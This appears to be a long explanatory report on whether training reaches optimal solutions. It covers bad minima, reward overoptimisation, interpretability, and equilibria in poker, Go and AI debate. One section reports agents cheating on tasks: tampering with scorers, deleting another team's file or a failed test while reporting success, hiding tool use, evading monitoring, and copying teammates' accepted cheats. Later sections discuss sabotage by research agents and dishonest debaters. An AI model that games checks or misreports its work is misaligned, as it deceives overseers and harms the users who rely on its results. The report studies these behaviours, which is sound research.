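If two runs give different answers to a question that has one correct answer, at least one is wrong, so disagreement can reveal an error even when nobody knows the correct answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence, partly because developers can rarely afford many runs. If one seed in ten leads to the wrong rule, five runs would still all learn the correct one 59% of the time. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 45% after five successes and no failures, and 3.7% after 80 successes and no failures.

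More runs don't help if all of them make the same mistake. All 100 of McCoy's models gave the wrong label to the same 526 of the 9,815 standard test examples. If the models had made their errors independently, the chance of even one such example would be practically zero. McCoy and colleagues note that some of these examples arguably have incorrect labels. Others require counting or knowledge of the world, such as the length of a forearm. The models also shared their training data and nearly all their initial weights, so their shared errors are not surprising.

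Training runs that start from different weights can still closely agree on a wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied nine runs of a language model with 160 million parameters, three with different seeds, three with different data orders and three with different initial parameters. The models were tested on sentences in which a name occurs twice, and at one stage of training their average accuracy was 27.7%, which is worse than chance. Replacing the second occurrence of the name with a different name weakened the preference for the wrong answer in all nine runs.

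Repeated runs also provide only limited evidence about global optimality. A run with a lower training loss shows that the others did not reach a global optimum, but if all of them reach the same loss, they may all have missed a better setting, as the AdamW runs described earlier did.

### Perfect training accuracy, much worse on new images

For image classifiers, it is possible to compare networks that have all reached the best possible training accuracy. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, deliberately looked for networks that fit the training images perfectly but do badly on new ones. Their method has three steps:

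1. Make several copies of every training image, black out a random part of each copy and give each one a random label.
2. Train a network until it has memorised these meaningless labels.
3. Continue training the same network on the original images with their correct labels.

They applied the method to four architectures and four image datasets, running each set-up five times, and compared the results with ordinary training from random weights.

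Plain stochastic gradient descent reached 100% training accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both from an ordinary starting point and from one produced by first memorising random labels. Test accuracy was 84.8% from the ordinary starting point but only 56.0% from the other. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the difference in test accuracy was as large as 40 percentage points.

The size of the weight changes suggests why. Training changed the ResNet-18 weights by 95% of their final size when it started from random weights, but by only 21% when it started from the memorising network. In the second case, training seems to have stopped at a nearby solution that fitted the correct labels but kept much of the complexity the network had needed to memorise the random ones.

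Both networks are global optima if the objective is the share of training images that the network gets wrong, because that share can't go below zero. But classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which is never exactly zero. If a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling all the weights and biases in its last layer lowers the cross-entropy further, so there is always a better setting.

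Scaling up the last layer does not make the bad network more accurate, because it never changes which class gets the highest score. Suppose there are ten classes and the correct one leads every other by at least 10 units on each training image. The loss is then at most about 0.0004. Doubling the last layer makes the lead at least 20 units and brings the loss below 0.00000002. With enough scaling, the bad network's loss can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value while the network is still right on only 56.0% of the test images. Developers therefore cannot rule out such a network by requiring a small optimality gap, however small they make it.

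Liu and colleagues also tried common additions to training, which removed much of the damage:

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With an L2 penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |

The L2 penalty and the altered images change the training objective, so they can make the bad solution score worse. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, affects only the path of training, yet it almost eliminated the difference. So when several solutions fit the data equally well, the optimiser as well as the objective affects which one training reaches.

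Liu and colleagues' result proves that gradient descent can reach bad solutions, but it does not show how often this happens by accident. People don't normally start by training on random labels, and Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary runs from different random starts tend to generalise about equally well.

### Reward that rises while quality falls

Liu's networks trained on correct labels, but those labels did not determine how the networks would classify new images. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measures what happens when the objective itself is flawed.

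Gao and colleagues wanted to know how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as training raises the score from a learned reward model. Measuring true quality with human judges would have taken too many labels, so they used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then used reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling to raise the proxy score, and recorded the gold score.

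With both methods, too much optimisation eventually lowered the gold score. For reinforcement learning, they described the gold score, measured from its starting value, with the formula

R = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_start)

Here π_start is the policy before training, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. At first the gold score rises roughly in proportion to d. It peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value when log d = a/b. At that point, d is e times as large as at the peak, so the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times as large. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148 nats.

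Developers can use the formula to decide when to stop only if they know the constants, and finding those requires measuring true quality. The proxy's size helps predict the constants, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data. The gold model is also a simplification because it always applies the same standard, whereas people disagree with one another and change their minds.

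Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first building a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They had no gold model, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers in comparisons.

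The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for this particular formula. Correcting for a preference for long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

These curves do not reveal whether any of the policies was at the global optimum of its training objective.

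### Cheating by deployed agents

The same problem occurs in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The security company Gray Swan began publishing rates of this behaviour in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

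Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

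| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but the order of neighbouring models is less certain. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The models also differ in size, data and training methods, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the differences, unlike the experiments with seeds.

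The rates also do not show whether training fell short of an optimum. If the checks used in training accepted the same shortcuts, a policy that cheats could be globally optimal for that reward. If those checks reliably caught and penalised cheating, the cheating would suggest that training had not reached the optimum, or that good behaviour in training had not carried over to new tasks. Researchers would need access to the training rewards to tell these cases apart.

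The measured rate also depends on what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it did not use the engine in any of five attempts. If the definition had made no difference, the chance of a split this complete would be about 1 in 53,000. The first 20 attempts may therefore reflect an ambiguous instruction as much as a tendency to cheat, although the ambiguity does not explain why the model did not disclose its use of the engine.

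UK AISI defines cheating more narrowly in its own evaluations, as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor checks the record of each run and can miss cases, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a more reliable count for the planted loopholes but does not detect the use of any others.

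Models also cheat outside evaluations. Zhang's study for the research organisation Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of misrepresenting success appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the set.

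The same checkpoint can cheat at very different rates in different situations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

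After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate for an agent working alone is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will behave in a team.

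## Evidence from inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the inputs and situations that someone thought to try. Developers can also examine the checkpoint's weights. They can measure how the loss changes when they change the weights, or try to work out what the weights compute.

### Gradient and curvature

A gradient or curvature measurement can prove that a checkpoint is not optimal. If the gradient of the full training loss is not zero, or the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, a small enough step in the right direction lowers the loss. As the one-parameter example showed, neither measurement can prove that a local minimum is global.

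Two weight settings that compute the same function can have very different loss curvature. This is one difficulty with using curvature to separate good minima from bad ones, which some researchers have hoped to do because wide valleys might generalise better than narrow ones. For example, suppose a network has two weights in series and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss and compute the same function, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second.

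### The straight path from start to finish

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, looked further than the immediate surroundings of a checkpoint. They took a network's initial weights θ₀ and final weights θ₁ and computed the training loss along the straight line between them:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α from 0 to 1

They did this for seven models that performed well on standard tasks and found no significant obstacle. For networks that classify handwritten digits, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. For a convolutional network, the line crossed one low barrier near the starting point. For a generative model, the line crossed a separate local minimum with a high loss, but training had gone around it.

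This is good evidence that these networks did not have to escape a series of local minima during training, but it is not evidence that they reached the global minimum. In the one-parameter example, the loss also falls smoothly from 2.01 to 0.29 along the straight path from w = 1.5 to w = 0.96, and that path ends in the wrong valley. Goodfellow and colleagues also acknowledge that their models may have been easy to train because earlier researchers had searched for settings that worked.

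### Paths between separately trained models

Goodfellow and colleagues did find a barrier on the straight line between two networks trained with different seeds. Networks separated by such a barrier can still be in the same valley. With the same two-weight loss, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss, and the point halfway between them has a loss of 0.32, but the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins them and has zero loss everywhere. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) summarises later studies, which found that curved paths of nearly constant loss generally connect pairs of trained networks.

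The order of the neurons can also create a barrier. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has incoming weights of 1 and −1. Swapping its neurons gives −1 and 1 without changing the function. Halfway between the two versions, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. Renumbering the neurons of one version to match the other removes the barrier. For image classifiers, most of the evidence suggests that different runs end in the same basin after such renumbering. A basin is a region in which straight lines between models cross no significant barrier.

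A loss barrier can separate text classifiers that generalize differently. Juneja and colleagues compared BERT models fine-tuned by McCoy and colleagues, choosing the five best and five worst on HANS sentences where word overlap is misleading. The loss on ordinary test examples stayed low along lines between the weights of two good models or two bad ones, but rose to a clear barrier between a good model and a bad one.

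They then measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models and grouped the models accordingly. These groups predicted performance on HANS much better than curvature did. Models in the smaller group tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group took account of grammar but tended to use a different shortcut based on it, so even they had not necessarily learned the intended solution.

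On a paraphrase task, longer training moved some models from the edge of the worse group towards the better one, but models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the groups' basins are distinct local minima that can trap training. Their evidence falls slightly short of this conclusion, because a curved path between the basins could still avoid the barrier. They also tried reordering the neurons and found no better match, but they could not check every possible order.

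A developer could use this method to discover that several runs had learned different strategies, even without a test designed to detect the difference, but the method would not identify the right strategy.

### The local learning coefficient

Large networks usually have many directions in which the weights can change with almost no effect on the loss. Curvature describes these directions poorly. For example, w⁴ rises on both sides of w = 0 but has zero curvature there, just like a flat function.

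Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, uses the local learning coefficient λ to distinguish such cases. It is the same λ that Carroll and colleagues used as a measure of complexity in the regression experiments. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it by the volume V(ε) of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks to zero,

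V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. For the loss w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. For w⁴ it is 1/4, and a completely flat direction adds nothing. If all N parameters have positive curvature, λ is N/2, as *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes. A lower λ means that the weights can change more freely without raising the loss, which makes the solution simpler in this sense.

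Nobody can compute this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the checkpoint w* and run a noisy form of gradient descent that wanders through the low-loss region, with a pull back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

where n is the number of examples and β controls how closely the sampler keeps to low losses. If the pull is weak, this gives 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, as it should. The sampler may need many passes through the data, and the result depends on the strength of the pull. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the pull should be weak enough for the samples to cover the minimum but strong enough to keep them away from neighbouring ones.

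Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ̂ while training a language model with 3 million parameters. The estimate levelled off briefly several times, and most of the periods between these plateaus matched a change in the model. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Between then and step 17,000, it formed attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use the token that followed it. The researchers found no significant change in the last period.

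In a small regression transformer, λ̂ fell during two later stages. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at learning from examples with unusually large inputs. Hessian-based measures did not show clear boundaries between the stages.

Researchers can therefore use λ̂ to notice that something has changed, even when they don't know what to look for. These results do not establish that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour, and Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet fully accounts for the falls. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the link between the theory and ordinary gradient training conjectural. UK AISI's list of open problems includes whether such measures can predict when a model's honesty will change abruptly.

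*Patterning* (2026) explains that, among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest λ. This may help explain which solution training finds, but λ does not show whether a better one exists. Both minima in the one-parameter example have a λ of 1/2, although the loss at one is 0.60 lower. The definition of λ covers only a region around w* in which no setting has a lower loss, and the pull keeps the sampler close to that region, so a better solution farther away would not affect the estimate.

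### An algorithm for modular addition

A network's weights determine its output on every possible input, so reading the algorithm from the weights would also show what the network does on untested inputs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

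On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. If each hour is an angle of 30°, the sum is 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The transformer did something similar for numbers from 0 to 112:

1. It turned the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb, where ω is a multiple of 2π/113.
2. It combined them with identities such as cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.
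3. It gave each possible answer c a score of cos ω(a + b − c), which is highest for the correct answer.

The network added these scores for several values of ω. With ω = 2π/113 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a small error could change the result. For other values of ω, different wrong answers score close to 1, so adding the scores gives the correct answer a larger lead. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network used this algorithm by analysing its weights and internal signals and by removing particular frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same identities in a model that generates images of the answers.

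The transformer first memorised the training examples and did poorly on new ones. The trigonometric algorithm then formed gradually, and training later removed the memorised answers. Only in this last phase did performance on new examples improve suddenly, a change known as grokking, although measurements inside the network had shown the algorithm earlier.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the removal of the memorised solution to weight decay, which penalises the more complex weights that memorisation requires. If so, the memorising checkpoint fitted its training data but was not optimal for the full objective of training loss plus weight penalty, because the later checkpoint achieves a lower value.

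Other accurate networks learn yet another algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that networks similar to Nanda's often average the positions of the two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies towards 7 o'clock, and the average of 1 and 1 lies at 1 o'clock. These directions are opposite, so both points lie on the same line through the centre, and that line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, because their average is the centre. The network needs several frequencies to cover such cases.

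Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the two algorithms as they varied the network's width and attention strength. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the averaging method in parallel. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another equally accurate network. Even a correct explanation does not show whether the network is globally optimal, because different weights might give the right answers with a lower loss.

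### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of this kind to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single attention head, which gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copied the numbers that received the most attention.

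Each proof has two parts. A program calculates a bound from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this bound can never exceed the true accuracy. The simplest program tries all 16.8 million possible inputs. Programs that use more of the explanation need far fewer operations but give weaker bounds:

| Method | Accuracy is at least | Operations | Cost grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | v^(k+1) × k × d |
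| Check combinations of three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | v³ × k² |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ | v² × k² + v² × d |

Here v is the number of possible values, k is the length of the input, and d is the width of the network. Adding a fifth number to the input would require 80 times as much computation with the first method, but only about 1.6 times as much with the second.

The second method works because attention takes a weighted average. For the input 5, 9, 60, 12, it checks simpler inputs with the same maximum, 60, and the same last number, 12, but at most one other value, 5 or 9. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The third method saves more work by grouping many small numbers together and assuming the worst case for them.

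The bounds get weaker because no explanation covers everything in the network, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the most harmful way. For example, a hundred independent errors of size 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it establishes how they combine. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude too high, and the resulting proof guaranteed essentially nothing. In deeper networks, errors can build up across more layers.

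If accuracy is the objective, such a bound also proves that the network is close to optimal. No network can exceed 100% accuracy, so the second method proves that this one is at most 4.7 percentage points below the best possible. But the proof requires an exact definition of the correct answer. Finding the largest of four numbers has one, but most tasks people give a language model do not.

### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

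Even networks with a few hundred parameters can be too complicated to explain in this way. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's accuracy derived from its structure. A good explanation should be at least as accurate as an estimate from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says such estimates are desirable partly because random testing takes extremely long to measure the probability of rare catastrophic outputs.

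ARC spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest of these handles two numbers with ten parameters and makes an error about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC explained this error rate almost exactly and then wrote better weights by hand. With these weights, the first neuron ends at max(0, x₁ − x₀) and the second at max(0, x₀ − x₁), so comparing the two always gives the right answer. This proves that training missed the highest possible accuracy. The trained weights could still be better on the training objective, which was cross-entropy with a little weight decay.

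ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that is right 98.5% of the time. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the network's 16 neurons compute (one example is the largest number so far), but most of the others had too many connections to separate.

The partial explanation was enough to design a network with 99% accuracy. However, that network has 22 neurons, so it does not prove that a 16-neuron network could do better. ARC still cannot estimate the trained network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by random testing, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

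### Large models at the end of 2026

No existing explanation of a large language model is complete enough for a proof of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that a Google DeepMind team made a year earlier.

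Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic uses monitors based on this approach. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor might detect a model using an unintended solution on a particular input, but it does not establish how the model would behave on all other inputs.

Another approach is to train models that are easier to explain. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models in which most weights are forced to be zero, so each neuron has only a few dozen connections. An explanation of such a model does not necessarily apply to an ordinary model trained on the same data, because the two may have learned different algorithms.

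Some researchers are more optimistic about ordinary models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers at the company Goodfire can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence, including a finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The post also cautions that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

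An increase of 2.9% is small enough for a rough understanding of how a model works, but it is large when checking optimality, because models trained with Muon and AdamW differed by only 2–4%. Understanding individual neurons also does not explain how they work together, a problem ARC has not yet solved for a network with 16 neurons.

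## Games and debate: measuring distance from an equilibrium

The tests described so far compare a checkpoint with a fixed objective. When two models train by competing, each one's reward also depends on what the other does, so improving one changes the objective for the other. The counterpart of a global optimum is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In some games, researchers can calculate exactly how far a strategy is from equilibrium, whatever method produced it, but in others, including the debates that some researchers hope to use for training advanced AI, they can only look for an opponent that beats it.

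### Exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The value of the game is the average result when both sides play perfectly. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than that value an opponent can win by playing the best response to it.

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, an opponent who always makes the same choice averages:

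- with rock, 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- with paper, 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1
- with scissors, 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

No mixture of rock, paper and scissors does better than paper alone. The value of the game is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.1 per round. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero.

Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would not reveal this weakness. Every strategy averages zero against its own copy, so the reward curve is flat whether the strategy is good or bad. Beating the latest opponent does not guarantee progress either, because a model can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous strategy each time.

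Exploitability can be bounded even if nobody knows the value of the game. Suppose one player's strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least a, and the other player's strategy keeps that payoff to at most b. The value must lie between a and b, so neither strategy has an exploitability above b − a. This bound is the same kind of certificate as the duality bound for small networks.

### Poker, where the calculation is exact

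*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017; an extended version of their 2015 article in Science) did this for a form of poker that people play competitively, with two players and fixed bet sizes. The game has about 14 trillion situations in which a player has to decide what to do, even when symmetric situations are counted only once.

The program played against itself. In each situation it tracked its regret for every action, meaning how much better that action would have done than its actual play, and then favoured the actions with the most regret. In the standard version of this method, the average of the strategies over all rounds approaches an equilibrium. The program ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each.

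The researchers then calculated the exploitability of the finished strategy by working out what a perfect opponent would do against it. A faster method that uses regularities in the game made this feasible. Experts had long thought it impossible for a game this large, because it seemed to require going through the whole tree of possible hands.

To decide how small was small enough, they imagined a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds (the big blind is the unit of stakes), so luck alone could hide an average advantage of

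1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand

The strategy's exploitability was below this threshold, so even a lifetime of perfect play could not reliably show that it has a weakness.

This is a much stronger result than a flat training curve because the calculation uses only the finished strategy, so it holds even if the training algorithm did not work as intended. But the strategy is essentially a table of probabilities for every situation, and no one could make such a table for Go or for debates in ordinary language.

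### Go, where an opponent gives only a lower bound

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It learned mainly through self-play and, on average, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network for its output in any position, but had no access to the weights.

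The opponent learned to make KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the paper's authors learned to carry it out without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The opponent won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move. If each side moves first half the time, the value of Go is a 50% win rate, so this version's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. These wins prove that its strategy was far from optimal, but another opponent might win more often.

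*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developers had already tried, was to start a small share of self-play games from positions typical of the attack. The second was to train the program to resist the latest attacker, then train a new attacker against it, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture caused the weakness.

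The first two defences worked well against the attackers used to build them, but not against new ones:

| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

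Training the opponent in the first row took about 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, and training the one that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computation spent on the program it beat. The opponent in the first row used a new trick that gets KataGo to needlessly give away two stones. The others used variations of the cyclic attack that people can easily defend against.

The defences made attacks harder, especially against programs that search more. The attacker's 42% win rate in the last row does not establish exploitability, since an exact copy of the program would win half its games. It is still a very poor result for the program, because the attacker is a weak Go player apart from this one trick.

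The nine rounds also show that a weak attacker can make a program look safe. The programs from rounds five, six and eight seemed robust against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in local minima.

The vision transformer was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only meets an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may have little reason to explore and can settle into a local equilibrium. They inferred this by ruling out convolutional networks and did not test it directly.

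### A safety case based on debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a game for training AI systems on questions too difficult for people to judge directly. One model defends an answer and another looks for flaws. They narrow their disagreement to something a person can check, and the person's judgement determines the reward.

For example, one model might write a large change to a program while the other reviews it. The reviewer points out that a function gives the wrong result, and the author cites a library's documentation to argue that the result is correct. The reviewer answers that the program uses a different version of the library. A person can check the version without understanding the whole program.

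The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, first mentioned at the start, applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back papers. The main concern is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
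2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps this share from growing.
4. A system with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The equilibrium in the first claim is between complete policies, not between moves in one debate. Neither model could raise its average reward over all debates with different weights.

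### What supports the first claim

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. The first is that models of a realistic size can play an approximate global equilibrium. They expect a mathematical proof to establish this for a particular form of debate. The proof would have to show that the second model needs only moderately more computation than the first.

The next claim is that training has reached a local equilibrium, where neither model can improve by making a small change. The proposed evidence is that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. This is much weaker than a proof, because rewards can level off on a plateau, and in a zero-sum game two models can keep changing in response to each other without any trend in their average reward.

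The last claim is that this local equilibrium is also approximately global. Buhl and colleagues first argue that training could find a global equilibrium in a reasonable time, because fast algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence, since debate is not such a game. Debates might also have to be enormous to turn what a model has learned from many examples into step-by-step arguments.

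They then argue that the global equilibrium is the most likely outcome of training, unless the models deliberately avoid exploring better strategies. They describe this as mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank in their diagram. Training could get stuck in a local minimum, and they say they "do not currently have good evidence against" this. A model could also use knowledge of the loss landscape to manipulate its own training, but they assume that the system in their example is not capable enough to do so.

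UK AISI hopes that learning theory can help. Besides the question about detecting local minima mentioned at the start, it asks whether some learning rate would guarantee that debate training converges to an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy. A test for local minima would support only the second part of the claim. The third part requires a way to tell a bad local minimum from a good one, and measurements around a single checkpoint can't do that.

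### Prover-estimator debate

The safety case relies on a form of debate introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments whose flaw neither model can find, even if both know there is one.

For example, a fast test can show that a large product of two primes is not itself prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. A dishonest model can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. The other model knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false but can't tell which one to challenge.

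In the new protocol, the model that makes the argument is the prover, and its opponent is the estimator, which only has to give probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
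4. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover gains or loses reward depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly. The estimator receives the opposite reward.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the estimator first gives a probability of 0.5, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.9. A prover that said "too low" earns 0.4, multiplied by a factor that grows each round. Because later rounds count for more, an estimator that lies early loses more when its estimates become inconsistent or a person checks them.

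In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of q ranges a probability of 1/q of containing a factor. The prover can't find the factor either, so it can't choose a range where this estimate is far off. It therefore gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

### The stability assumption

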